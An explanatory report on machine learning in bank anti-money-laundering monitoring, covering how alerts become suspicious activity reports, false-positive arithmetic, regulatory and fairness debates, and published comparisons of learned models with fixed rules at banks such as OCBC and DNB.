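# Machine learning in anti-money-laundering: errors, over-reporting and who answers for the decisions

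## How banks look for money laundering and how their errors are counted

Money laundering disguises where criminal money came from so that its owners can spend or invest it openly. Accounts usually divide it into three stages: placement, when the proceeds enter the financial system; layering, when a string of payments hides the trail; and integration, when the money returns to its owners looking like lawful wealth. Nobody knows how much money is laundered, but *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate of 2 to 5 percent of the world's economic output each year.

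Much laundered money passes through a bank at some point, so governments require banks to monitor their customers' payments and report suspicions to the authorities. The United States began imposing such duties with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Britain made monitoring compulsory in 2007, when most of its banks were already doing it. There are far too many payments to check by eye, so banks rely on transaction monitoring, the automated search of customers' payments and behaviour for signs of laundering. For decades the software consisted mainly of fixed rules. Banks now add machine learning, which derives its criteria from past data, and some use language models to help write up cases.

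The end product is the suspicious activity report (many countries call it a suspicious transaction report), a confidential document that a bank must file when it suspects crime. American institutions filed more than 4.1 million in 2025, a record, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which draws on official counts.

### From a payment to a police file

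Suppose a student rents out their bank account to a stranger. Over two days, eleven people the student has never met pay in a total of £9,000, and nearly all of it then goes to an account abroad in one payment. None of the twelve payments looks odd by itself, but the student is now a money mule, a person whose account criminals use to move the proceeds of crime.

The bank's payment system records each payment and copies it, usually with the customer's details, to a separate monitoring platform, which a software vendor probably built. ACAMS (2010), a professional body for anti-money-laundering specialists, surveyed more than 50 large institutions with the accounting firm Ernst & Young. It found that 64 percent had bought their system, 11 percent had built their own and most of the rest combined the two. But 64 percent said that the bought product needed additional customisation, and a further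 16 percent said that it needed a great deal. So the vendor supplies the software and a set of ready-made scenarios, while the bank sets the limits and is responsible for them. Tariq and Hassani, the first of whom works at ING Bank, say that banks hardly need real-time detection because the reporting deadlines are long, and cite a window of 60 calendar days in the American filing instructions.

If the student's account meets the criteria, the platform raises an alert, which flags the customer or the transaction for review. Most institutions in the ACAMS survey ranked alerts by risk, linked related ones and filtered out known false alarms before anyone read them. An analyst, who may work for the bank or an outsourcing firm, then does a first review. The analyst checks a few facts, such as the customer's age, stated income and usual payments, and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator.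 The investigator looks at where the money came from and went, may ask the customer for an explanation, and writes a recommendation.

The bank decides whether to report, and in practice the decision is made by its compliance officer or staff acting under that person. American law requires a bank to name a compliance officer and to have internal controls, staff training and independent testing of the whole programme, according to a 2020 study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An alert that does not lead to a report goes no further. A 2019 process diagram by the accounting firm PwC describes such an alert as "treated as a false positive and discounted with no further work performed".

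The report goes to the financial intelligence unit, the national body that receives and analyses such reports. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Police and prosecutors can search its database, and in each of the 94 federal judicial districts a team from several agencies periodically reads the reports from its area. At the end of 2019 FinCEN said that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60 percent of reports. The FBI said that it searched all of them electronically. GAO estimated from its own survey that 72 percent of investigators at six federal agencies had used bank reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. That figure covers reports of large cash transactions as well as reports of suspicious activity, and it does not show how many of the reports were useful.

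Banks get very little feedback on the reports they file. The student's case might lead to an arrest two years later or to nothing, and the analyst who opened it would probably never find out. Financial institutions told GAO (2024) that more updates on priority threats and more tips on improving their reports would help them.

The supervisor is the authority that examines a bank's controls and can penalise it. It plays no part in the student's case at the time, but its examiners later check whether the bank's rules suit its customers, whether analysts closed alerts for good reasons, and whether the bank failed to file reports it should have filed.

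Respondents to the ACAMS survey estimated that monitoring systems produced about half of their meaningful investigations. They attributed about a third to referrals from staff who noticed something unusual, and the rest to checks on new customers.

### What the models compute

A threshold rule compares activity with a fixed limit. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so a classic rule flags somebody who makes five deposits of $3,000 in one day. In the student's case, a rule might flag any account that takes in more than £5,000 and sends out 90 percent of it within 48 hours. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it fired, but a mule who learns the limit can avoid triggering it by handling £4,900 at a time. Rules create the first alerts in most banks, and 96 percent of the ACAMS respondents used them.

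A classifier learns from old transactions or alerts, each labelled with how it turned out. Developers describe each one by a set of measurements, such as the number of payments in the last hour, the total value over the last week and the number of different counterparties. A training algorithm then finds the combinations of measurements that best separate the suspicious cases from the others. The most common type of classifier, gradient-boosted trees, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier gives each case a score, and the bank chooses the score above which someone must review the case. Most labels are the verdicts of earlier investigators, who will have missed some laundering.

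A classifier's position in the process affects which cases it can find. Tariq and Hassani propose using it as a second filter, after cautious rules have raised the alerts. It discards the alerts that look like mistakes, and people review the rest. Slides by the consultancy Davies (2024) describe the same idea, with machine learning that sorts alerts by risk or closes some of them automatically. Such a filter can save labour, but it cannot find a launderer whom the rules missed. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) let the classifier score every payment and keep the old rules only as a reference for auditors. This can find new cases, but it can also lose some that the rules would have caught.

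Anomaly detection needs no labels. The software compares each customer's activity with their own past or with that of similar customers, and flags the customers who differ most. One popular method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each account from the others; unusual accounts tend to take fewer. Unusual activity isn't necessarily criminal, since a customer who inherits a house and sells it will also look very unusual for a month. Banks use anomaly scores as a separate source of alerts or, as Tariq and Hassani do, as an additional input to the classifier.

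A network model, or graph model, treats accounts as points and payments as arrows between them. Investigators did this with charts long before machine learning. Tariq and Hassani's program follows money for up to five steps and calculates how much of it each account passes on, which separates the accounts where a flow starts from those in the middle and those where it ends. The student's account would stand out as a pass-through, and more so if thirty other accounts paid into the same account abroad. But a bank can see only the payments to or from its own customers, which limits the method. Nahimana and Gaba report that in Rwanda it is currently neither technically nor legally feasible to link accounts across the rival mobile-money networks and the banks in the detail that a useful graph needs.

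After an alert has been raised, language models can summarise the customer's file for the analyst, or draft the account of the investigation and the narrative part of the report. Their typical error is a wrong or missing fact in a document that a compliance officer then signs.

A Chartis Research survey found that over 20 percent of banks had AI fully in operation in monitoring transactions for money laundering, compared with one in three in fraud prevention. *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), a review of 33 studies, still describes the replacement of rules by machine learning as more of an aspiration than a reality. Both can be right because most of the machine-learning models in use are added on top of the rules and don't replace them.

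### Three error rates and one example

Banks call an alert a "false positive" when reviewers decide it is not suspicious, but that decision does not prove that the customer is innocent. Yield, which statisticians call precision, is the share of reviewed alerts that reviewers confirm as suspicious. Recall is the share of all true cases that the system flags.

A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers. Its model flags 80 percent of the launderers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other customers.

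| | Launderers | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 80 percent, by assumption. Yield is 800 out of 10,790 alerts, or 7.4 percent, so 92.6 percent of the alerts are false. Yet the model flagged only 1 percent of the innocent customers. The 92.6 percent and the 1 percent both count the same 9,990 people, but the first divides them by the number of alerts and the second by the number of innocent customers. People call both the "false positive rate", which causes a good deal of confusion.

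The reason for the low yield is the base rate, the share of customers who launder money in the first place. If $p$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of innocent customers flagged, then

$$\text{yield} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Better recall would hardly raise the yield. Even a model that caught all 1,000 launderers would have a yield of only 9.1 percent. To make half of its alerts true at 80 percent recall, the bank would have to cut $f$ from 1 percent to about 0.08 percent. If launderers were ten times as common, the same model would have a yield of 45 percent, so yields are a poor way to compare two banks' systems unless their customers are alike.

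In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised the US Congress on technical questions, studied whether computers could screen international wire transfers for laundered money. OTA's *Technologies for Detecting Money Laundering* put the illicit share at around 0.05 percent of transfers. OTA divided estimates of all the money laundered in the world by the value of all transfers through the United States, and called the result preliminary and highly uncertain. It then considered a hypothetical system that classified 95 percent of transfers correctly. Out of 40,000 transfers, 20 would be illicit. The system would catch 19 of them but also flag 1,999 legitimate transfers, so 99 percent of what it flagged would be legitimate. OTA's *Conclusions and Policy Options* judged that fully automatic screening of wire transfers alone would probably not work, and warned that a flood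 of false leads would make the system lose credibility with the police.

A bank can improve its yield by demanding stronger evidence before it raises an alert. Suppose a stricter setting in the example flags only 0.1 percent of innocent customers but catches only 40 percent of launderers. Yield rises from 7.4 to 28.6 percent, but the number of launderers who get through rises from 200 to 600. Nahimana and Gaba tested their models on 1.43 million artificial payments, of which roughly one in a thousand was laundering. One classifier, set to a very high confidence threshold, raised 72 alerts, and 64 of them were right, a yield of 89 percent. But the data contained roughly 1,400 laundering payments, so the classifier's recall was below 5 percent.

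In live use, the temptation to judge a system by its yield is stronger, because a bank can calculate yield from its own files but has no list of the launderers it missed. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, told firms in *Automated Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2007) not to cut alerts merely to improve their performance statistics, and advised them to look for suspicious activity that their existing rules missed. The consultancy Protiviti (2023) also argues against tuning a system on the ratio of alerts to reports alone, though one of the extra measures it prefers, few criticisms from auditors and regulators, does not measure laundering caught either.

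### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

Almost every discussion of the subject repeats the claim that about 95 percent of alerts are false, but the basis for the figure is unclear. Tariq and Hassani give it as an average and cite a blog post of "mind-blowing" money laundering statistics by Persona, a company that sells identity checks. Nahimana and Gaba write that rates of false alerts often exceed 90 to 95 percent. Furst gives the same range in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a February 2017 guest post on the blog of the software vendor DataVisor, and attributes it to a PwC report. That report is the earliest source named in this chain, but Furst's sentence doesn't specify how many banks PwC looked at, or whether "false" meant an alert that an analyst closed at once or one that never led to a report of suspicious activity.

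The older ACAMS survey, from 2010, defined what it counted. It asked compliance officers to estimate what percentage of their alerts were productive, meaning worth investigating, whether or not the investigation found anything suspicious. More than half of the respondents answered 10 percent or less, which implies that at least 90 percent of their alerts were false and would fit the familiar range. The average answer was 24 percent, which implies a false share of 76 percent, because a few institutions reported rates above 50 percent. These were estimates, and the false share would have been higher if only alerts that led to a report had counted as productive. Nothing connects this survey to PwC's range, though its results suggest that the range had some basis.

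OTA calculated a similar figure for a hypothetical system. When it raised the system's accuracy to 99 percent, the system flagged all 20 illicit transfers and 400 legitimate ones, so 95 percent of the flags were false. Even a decent detector should produce roughly that share of false flags when looking for something very rare, so a figure of that size is weak evidence that the rules are badly made.

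The best count from banks' own records comes from a trade group with an interest in lighter rules. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* collected data from 19 American banks with assets of about $50 billion or more. In 2017 the banks reviewed approximately 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts (4 percent). This is only a rough guide to the share of alerts that were useful. The true share could be higher, because investigators often merge several alerts into one report, or lower, because some reports began with a tip from staff rather than an alert.

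The institute also asked how many reports led the police to follow up with the bank. Among banks that tracked this, the median was 4 percent. If that held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 would have led to a follow-up. But police can use a report without contacting the bank, and GAO's findings suggest they often do, so this figure understates how useful the reports are. Screening against sanctions lists is a separate activity, and the same banks reported a median of 0.00004 percent true matches there. A false-alert rate for "compliance alerts" that combines the two will be much closer to 100 percent.

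There is less evidence from more recent years. EY (2018) interviewed banks in late 2017 and found that the rate at which alerts became reports had not improved since 2014, and that the gap between retail and corporate banking was widening. EY (2025), a survey of Nordic banks, found that false-positive rates remained high and that the banks expected more alerts over the following two years. FinCEN's official American statistics count the reports filed but not the alerts behind them. According to Forvis Mazars, banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million reports in 2025, 7.66 percent more than the year before. At the 2017 ratio of 25 alerts per report, that would mean about 55 million alerts, but it is unknown whether the ratio still holds. Better models would lower the ratio, but so would banks filing more reports to protect themselves, so a fall would not by itself show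 that the software had improved.

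## Four views of what the software should be allowed to do

Only about one alert in 25 leads to a report, so it is easy to agree that banks waste much of their effort. People disagree about why, and therefore about how much of the work banks should hand over to machine-learning models. Large banks and software vendors want models to do much of what fixed rules do now, and the American government encourages this. Economists who study reporting blame the penalties that banks face, which new software would not change. European supervisors accept models if the bank can explain them, test them and answer for the results. Fairness researchers and some supervisors worry about the honest customers the software flags.

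### Let models do most of the searching

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, makes the fullest case for learned models. It published *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* in July 2024 and *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* in August 2025.

The group argues that when banks first installed automated monitoring rules, they had almost no other way of spotting suspicious activity, so they relied on the rules to catch everything. Since then they have hired experienced investigators and data analysts, and have trained branch staff to refer what they notice. A system still set to catch everything repeats some of this work and takes up time that investigators could spend on serious cases.

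A rule also fires on only one or two facts and ignores the rest. The student who became a money mule had a small stated income, and the account showed a burst of payments from new people, a large transfer abroad and a login from an unfamiliar phone. Each of these is common among honest customers, so a rule based on any one of them would flag thousands of people. A classifier can weigh all four together. The Wolfsberg Group therefore wants monitoring systems to use device identifiers and internet addresses as well as payments, where the risk justifies it.

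The group compares the old scenarios to a "drag net" and blames them for "low quality, questionably suspicious filings". A classifier trained on those reports will flag more of the same. The group wants banks to grade their old reports and train models on the good ones, along with cases that began with a staff referral or a police request.

Banks that follow this reasoning have to accept that a new system may not find everything the old one treated as suspicious, as the Wolfsberg Group acknowledges. The group calls the aim of never losing a past report "No SAR/STR left behind" and thinks it is likely to produce an ineffective system. It also opposes the parallel run, in which a bank operates the old and new systems side by side for a set period. It would rather banks test the new model on historical data and ask experts to grade a sample of its alerts.

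The group would also lighten model validation, the independent check of whether a model does its job and where its limits lie. It argues that a flawed laundering model does not endanger a bank's finances as a flawed model of loan losses can, and that other controls may catch what it misses. If an imperfect model finds crime that the bank would otherwise have missed, the bank may be right to run it while some faults remain. Overlapping reviews by separate teams stretch the introduction of a new model from weeks to months. A bank that extends an approved model to another country may have to repeat the whole exercise, whereas the group would check only what had changed. One objection to the comparison with loans is that a bank may never learn that its laundering model is bad, while unpaid loans expose a bad loan model.

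The group criticizes rules but still recommends them for well-defined risks. It recommends classifiers where past investigations supply clear labels, and anomaly detection for schemes that nobody has yet described.

Official backing came in April 2026 with FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposal to rewrite the requirements for the anti-money-laundering programmes of banks and other financial firms. FinCEN starts from a law passed at the end of 2020, under which banks should direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. It accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. FinCEN encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI, and says that responsible experiments will not in themselves expose them to additional enforcement risk. But it requires no particular technology,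 and says a small local bank may assess its risks through what its staff know about their customers. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), FinCEN adds that it shares the industry's doubts about applying the banking regulators' guidance on model risk to anti-money-laundering work.

The proposal was not yet law in late October, when the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), still described it as a proposal. The newsletter also reports that the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, published a similar proposal in July.

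The Financial Technology Association, whose members include banks and payment firms, supports the direction of the proposal and particularly welcomes its encouragement of AI, though it asks for other changes (FTA, 2026). According to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026), two Republicans, French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, and Warren Davidson, wrote to FinCEN in June. They asked for a final rule that would let institutions use AI throughout their programmes, arguing that launderers are also adopting the latest tools.

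Vendors make the case more bluntly. Silent Eight's *Transitioning to Innovation in AML Monitoring* (2025) says older systems "generate noise instead of insight". Hawk, another vendor, argues that the cost of running two systems at once deters banks from changing. Both companies would gain if banks changed systems, and neither claim is evidence that the new systems find more crime.

Payment companies also argue for faster monitoring. In the conference magazine of the financial-policy forum Eurofi (2026), Marc Fungard of Stripe points out that banks file reports long after the suspicious event, and wants monitoring that models behaviour as payments happen. Tariq and Hassani saw little need for real-time detection, but they had the reporting deadline in mind, and a system can meet that deadline yet be too slow to stop the money from leaving.

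### Change the penalties first

Economists look for the fault later, when the bank decides whether to report. Suppose an investigator thinks a shopkeeper's cash deposits are very probably honest but cannot prove it. The supervisor may fine the bank if it stays silent and the shopkeeper turns out to be a launderer, but nobody is likely to complain if it reports an honest shopkeeper. The bank therefore files a report mainly to avoid blame, with little real suspicion, which is called defensive reporting.

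The best-known version of the argument is in Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), a formal model in which excessive fines lead banks to report so much that more reports can mean less information. The authorities use the reports to choose whom to investigate, and a list of nearly everybody doesn't help them choose. The Italian economists dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues call excessive and useless reporting a "crucial shortcoming" that any anti-money-laundering system has to deal with.

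Banks agree. The Wolfsberg Group says that supervisors' expectations have pushed its members to report whenever a warning sign appears and they cannot fully verify that the payment is legitimate, so the level of suspicion at which banks file has gradually fallen. A defensive report may remove the bank's risk of punishment, the group says, but it is unlikely to tell the police anything useful, and banks can file more reports than financial intelligence units can analyse. Banks have an interest in saying this, since they pay for the work and would like fewer fines. But the American government now accepts much of the argument. In explaining its proposal, FinCEN quotes the Treasury Secretary's criticism of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in supervision, and FinCEN (2026), in a one-page summary, promises to move programmes away from a "check-the-box" exercise.

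Anyone who accepts this diagnosis will expect little from new software. A better model changes which customers reach the investigator, but the investigator still has the same reason to report the doubtful ones. The bank may also use the time it saves to work through weaker alerts, and so report more. A model trained on the bank's past reports also learns from the defensive ones. On this view, governments would have to provide the remedy, through milder penalties for honest misses, some penalty for needless reports, or regular feedback from the police on which reports they used.

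The Wolfsberg Group suggests that software could help even if the penalties stayed the same. Banks file many doubtful reports because they lack the facts to rule out suspicion. A system that uses more than payment data might supply those facts and show that some seemingly suspicious activity has an ordinary explanation.

Defensive reports may also be more useful than their critics think. The GAO survey showed that federal investigators widely use bank reports, and a report that seemed pointless when the bank filed it could connect two suspects years later. The economists' argument assumes that extra reports do harm, by hiding the good ones or using up analysts' time. That harm should be smaller where police can search all the reports by computer.

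### Accept only models that the bank can answer for

Two European supervisors support moving beyond fixed rules, with safeguards. Simonas Krėpšta, an executive board member of AMLA, the European Union's new anti-money-laundering authority, writes in Eurofi's magazine that an effective response "requires moving beyond a purely rules-based approach". His condition is that safeguards such as transparency, explainability, data protection and sound model governance develop along with the tools. Andreas Schirk, who heads the money-laundering division at Austria's financial regulator, calls his approach "automation with accountability". He would use network models and anomaly detection more widely, while keeping explainability and human oversight for high-impact decisions.

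The condition follows from how supervisors examine banks. When an examiner asks why a bank never looked at a certain customer, the staff can point to a rule and show that the customer stayed under its limit. The examiner may think the limit foolish, but can see who set it. A model's score of 0.43 does not explain the decision by itself. Unless the bank can explain what produced the score and show that it tested the model before relying on it, the examiner cannot tell a reasonable miss from a careless one. The bank could also blame its vendor, even though the legal duty is the bank's.

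A supervisor at a seminar in March 2026 made a similar argument about customers. Eurofi's published summary, *AML challenges raised by AI, crypto and digital technologies*, does not name the speakers. The supervisor said people will doubt the legitimacy of the whole system if nobody can clearly state why a customer was blocked or an account closed, and concluded that such decisions need well-trained people. An industry representative agreed that automated controls must not look like a "black box" to supervisors, but wanted industry and supervisors to build confidence in automation rather than discourage it.

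Ante Žigman, who heads Croatia's financial supervisor, is less comfortable with the condition. He writes in the Eurofi magazine that explainability "may be the most challenging demand" in the field, and that over time it could hold supervisors back while criminals make full use of AI. He also suspects that supervisors' own teams are not ready for AI, even though they have to understand how well the banks' tools work and where they fail.

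### Protect the customers whom the software gets wrong

*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the Swiss research institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, describes how honest international students and temporary residents can look like money launderers. International guidance encourages banks to treat certain facts as signs of risk, including a newly opened account and a customer from abroad, and the combination counts for more. A foreign student has both, and also receives money from home. Software that follows the guidance may therefore flag foreign students far more often than other people, whatever they do with their accounts.

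They separate two ways in which a customer's country can affect a model. People from one country may make larger or more frequent payments, and the model may be reacting to the payments, which they regard as possibly acceptable. But if two customers behave in the same way and the model is still more likely to flag the one from country A, the country itself is affecting the result, which they would normally call unfair. They do not dispute the guidance, but they point out that regulators ask banks to use country and residency as signs of risk and also not to rely on such attributes without justification. A bank could reply that it is only following the guidance when it counts a customer's country directly.

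A customer who is wrongly flagged may have to answer questions about private payments, wait for a transfer or look for another bank. At the Eurofi seminar, a supervisor said that people who lose their accounts because a bank had fragmentary information lose confidence in the system, while the criminal networks that sometimes exploit them continue to operate. The case for legal limits rests largely on the secrecy of reports. A bank must not reveal that it has filed one, so the customer cannot challenge its contents. In most other uses of automated scoring, such as lending, the customer at least knows that the decision went against them. Schirk asks for transparency about automated decisions and "clear redress mechanisms", and EU law already restricts some decisions that software makes alone.

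Reports are secret because a launderer who hears about one can move the money. The secrecy rule is narrower than many customers, and perhaps some banks, suppose. Morrison Foerster describes a joint statement from September 2026 in which five American agencies reminded banks that the law protects the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. A bank can tell customers that a delay or closure may relate to suspected fraud, and can ask them where their money came from. Some of the silence therefore comes from the banks' own caution. But the statement created no new duties, and a bank can usually still choose to say nothing.

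FinCEN approaches the same problem through supervision. It wants banks to close accounts only because of real laundering risks and the facts of the case, and it hopes its proposal will free them from inappropriate pressure to close accounts. This might reduce unjustified closures, but it would not give customers anyone to appeal to.

### Where the views fit together

Few of these people and organizations hold only one of the views. The Wolfsberg Group wants machine-learning models, blames supervisors' expectations for defensive reporting, and agrees that a bank must be able to explain which risks its system covers, how the system reaches its results and how analysts should interpret them. FinCEN wants more machine learning, less box-ticking and fewer unjustified account closures. Krėpšta and Schirk want both better models and safeguards.

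Someone can hold several of these views at once because they concern different stages of the same process. A model affects which customers an analyst looks at, and penalties affect whether the bank then files a report. A supervisor examines both, perhaps a year later. Legal protection matters most to the customer whose account the bank has just frozen. A country could work on all of these. Better detection would also help honest customers, since fewer of them would be investigated because of false alerts.

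The remedies can still conflict. Lighter validation brings a model into use sooner, but supervisors want explanations that depend on testing and records. Milder penalties for missed cases should reduce needless reports, but would also give banks less reason to look hard. The effect on customers is also disputed. FinCEN expects that new technology may help banks serve people whom they now turn away as a category, but Multerer and colleagues are concerned that a model with access to customers' personal details may treat some groups worse than their behaviour warrants.

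### Where they part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that could in principle be established, such as whether learned models cut false alarms without missing more crime. The second part matters because a stricter threshold would also cut false alarms. Suppose a bank's old rules led to 1,000 reports a year, and its new model would lead to 700 of the same reports and 150 new ones. The Wolfsberg Group would ask whether the 300 lost reports were any good and would count the 150 as a gain. A sceptic would ask who graded the 300, because the bank saves money if they were worthless and seldom hears from the police whether they were. A test on historical data can list the lost reports, but only running both systems in parallel would show what the old one would have found in this month's payments. Even FinCEN warns banks against automatically dismissing customers who seem to be splitting up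 their cash deposits, since the money may come from drug trafficking.

Language models can write up a case much faster than an investigator can, and the parties also disagree about the effect this will have. Supporters expect investigators to spend the hours they save on harder cases. The economists argue that if the penalty for a missed case stays the same and a report takes less work to write, a bank has even less reason to close a doubtful alert. FinCEN's proposal makes the effect harder to predict, because it would relax enforcement just as drafting gets faster. If the number of reports rose, better detection could also be the cause, so somebody would have to find out whether the police used the additional reports.

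How well a supervisor can examine a model depends partly on what the supervisor wants to know. For a single alert, a bank can use feature attribution, which divides a model's score among its inputs, to show the examiner which facts counted most. It is harder to show that the model covers the risks it should. With rules, an examiner can compare a list of known laundering schemes with the list of rules. For models, the Wolfsberg Group proposes an inventory that matches each kind of risk to the measurements the model receives, followed by an analysis of which kinds of risk its alerts capture. The analysis matters more, because the inventory shows only that the model receives the right information, but the analysis cannot reveal a scheme that the model has never flagged. Banks think this sort of evidence, with lighter validation, should be enough. Supervisors have not agreed, and Žigman's doubts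 about their readiness suggest that some could not yet judge the evidence if they received it.

All sides rely on human review, often without saying how it would work. A representative of the online bank Revolut told the Eurofi seminar that AI had made its financial-crime staff ten times as productive, but that human judgement remains essential. The seminar summary gives no measurement for the productivity claim. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, argues that success increasingly depends on "recognizing when machine-generated intelligence should not be trusted". That is hard for an analyst with a long queue of alerts. Review can also correct only the cases that reach a reviewer, so it cannot catch a launderer with a low score unless the bank regularly samples customers below the threshold.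 And an analyst who opens a foreign student's file will find a new account and money from abroad, the same facts that raised the score, and may well agree with the software because of them.

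## Whether learned models raise fewer false alarms

In most published comparisons, learned models do better than fixed rules. But few of these comparisons come from live use, and the most detailed one that does covers one bank for one month.

Live use gives the strongest evidence, because analysts investigate the alerts as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcomes. In a back-test, a bank checks how a new model would have ranked old alerts with known outcomes. This is inexpensive and involves real customers, but it leaves out whatever the bank's old system overlooked. Synthetic data, which consists of computer-generated payments, is weaker still, since the people who write the program decide what laundering looks like. Percentages that a vendor or bank announces without explaining its method are the weakest evidence, even when they describe a live system, because readers cannot tell what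 was counted.

### One month of live use at OCBC

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OCBC, a large bank in Singapore, built to find money mules among its customers. All ten authors work at the bank.

The bank started from 2,176 records of 2,115 customers. In 1,680 of the records, the customer counted as a mule because the police had issued an order to seize the money or an investigator had concluded that the customer was a mule. Investigators had cleared the customer in the other 496. Mules make up a much smaller share of a bank's customers than of this sample, so the team added customers whom nobody had investigated, and treated them as honest, until there were five non-mules for every mule. That implies roughly 7,900 extra customers, a few of whom may have been undetected mules.

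The model uses gradient-boosted trees with 280 measurements of each customer as input. Most describe payments over the last 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out, or the last week's activity compared with the last six months'. Others cover the customer's age, how recently they opened an account, and their links to people the bank has already reported.

The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases each week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, so they see the top 0.3 to 0.5 percent. The old system consisted of five rule-based reports, each designed to pick out likely bad actors. Zhang and colleagues give the monthly alerts and the yield for both systems, and the numbers of mules and false alerts can be calculated from these.

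| | Rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in a month | 211 | 302 |
| Yield | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alerts | about 82 | about 33 |

The analysts opened 91 more alerts, confirmed about 140 more mules and spent less of their time on innocent customers.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. Zhang and colleagues claim a "60% incremental adverse detection beyond existing review workflows", but going from 129 mules to 269 is an increase of 109 percent, and a 60 percent increase would give about 206. The 60 percent may leave out mules whom another team would have found anyway, but Zhang and colleagues do not define it. They also describe 100 reviews a week over the four weeks of December 2025, which makes 400 rather than 302. At a yield of 89 percent, 400 reviews would mean 356 mules and 44 false alerts. With either number of reviews, the model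 raised fewer false alerts than the rules and found at least twice as many mules.

The 28-point gap in yield is too large to be chance, since with a few hundred alerts on each side the yields are uncertain by only a few points. The way the two systems were compared raises more doubts. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether both ran in the same month. The rules' 61 percent combines five reports, and the best of the five may have come closer to the model. The analysts who confirmed the mules could see the model's reasons, in a summary drafted by a language model, which may have made them more inclined to agree. A new model may also do unusually well at first because it catches mules who had gone undetected for some time.

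The result concerns mules, who are probably easier to learn about than other launderers. According to the review *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), laundering has no direct victims and can therefore go undetected for longer than card fraud. But a mule's account usually receives money from somebody who has just been defrauded and is likely to complain, so the police and the bank soon learn whose account it was. A bank looking for the proceeds of bribery has no such complaints to learn from. OCBC's rules also started from an unusually high yield. *Data-driven effort strengthens the fight against money laundering*, an analysis by Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, found that only about 5 percent of the alarms at a large Danish bank in 2019 led to a report. A model is therefore unlikely to raise the yield of general monitoring from 5 percent to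 89 percent.

### Back-tests on banks' old cases

OCBC's own back-test gave a precision of 91 percent, close to the 89 percent in live use. Both figures cover December 2025 and probably rest on many of the same reviewed customers, so their agreement is weak evidence that back-tests in general are reliable.

The best-documented back-test is older and comes from DNB, Norway's largest bank. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, trained gradient-boosted trees on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested them on the following six months. DNB's rules had flagged 2,557 of the 4,967 test transactions, and the bank had reported 147 of those to the authorities. The 2,410 that the rules had not flagged were ordinary transactions.

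An investigator would have to read about 1,565 transactions from the top of the model's ranking to find 95 percent of the reported ones. An investigator reading the rules' alerts in random order would have to read about 2,430 to find as many, so the model saved 36 percent of the work. The saving was 51 percent if the bank accepted finding only 80 percent of the reported transactions.

These savings are useful, but most of the transactions the model flagged were still false alarms. In this test, 5.7 percent of the transactions the rules flagged led to a report, compared with about 9 percent of those the model flagged at the 95 percent setting and about 12 percent at the 80 percent setting.

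Jullum and colleagues expected slightly better results in live use, because ordinary transactions are easier to tell apart from suspicious ones and a real bank has far more of them than the test set, which contained about one for every alert. They seem right about the share of transactions that investigators would have to read, but perhaps not about the number. If the model wrongly flagged even one in a thousand of a real bank's ordinary transactions, the additional alerts could cancel the saving. The result is therefore better evidence for using a model to sort alerts than for using one to search every payment.

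The public follow-up has mostly been research and training. The Norwegian Computing Center's *Data-driven anti-money laundering* describes an event that drew more than sixty participants from over ten banks, and two master's theses that used DNB's transaction data, but neither the event nor the theses provide results from a live system.

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) reports a larger reduction in false alarms in another back-test. Its model scores the alerts a bank's rules have raised, using facts about each customer and the people they deal with. On a real bank's data, it removed 80 percent of the false positives and kept over 90 percent of the true positives. At a bank where 4 alerts in 100 are true, that would raise the share of true alerts to about 16 percent, but the model would also remove up to one in ten of the true alerts.

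Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, used 20,000 real alerts about personal customers of Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They trained six kinds of model on the 2020 alerts and had them predict which of the 2021 alerts the bank had reported. They then measured how often each model scored a randomly chosen reported alert higher than a randomly chosen dismissed one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. Gradient-boosted trees did so 75.6 percent of the time, and logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted factors, did so 74.8 percent of the time.

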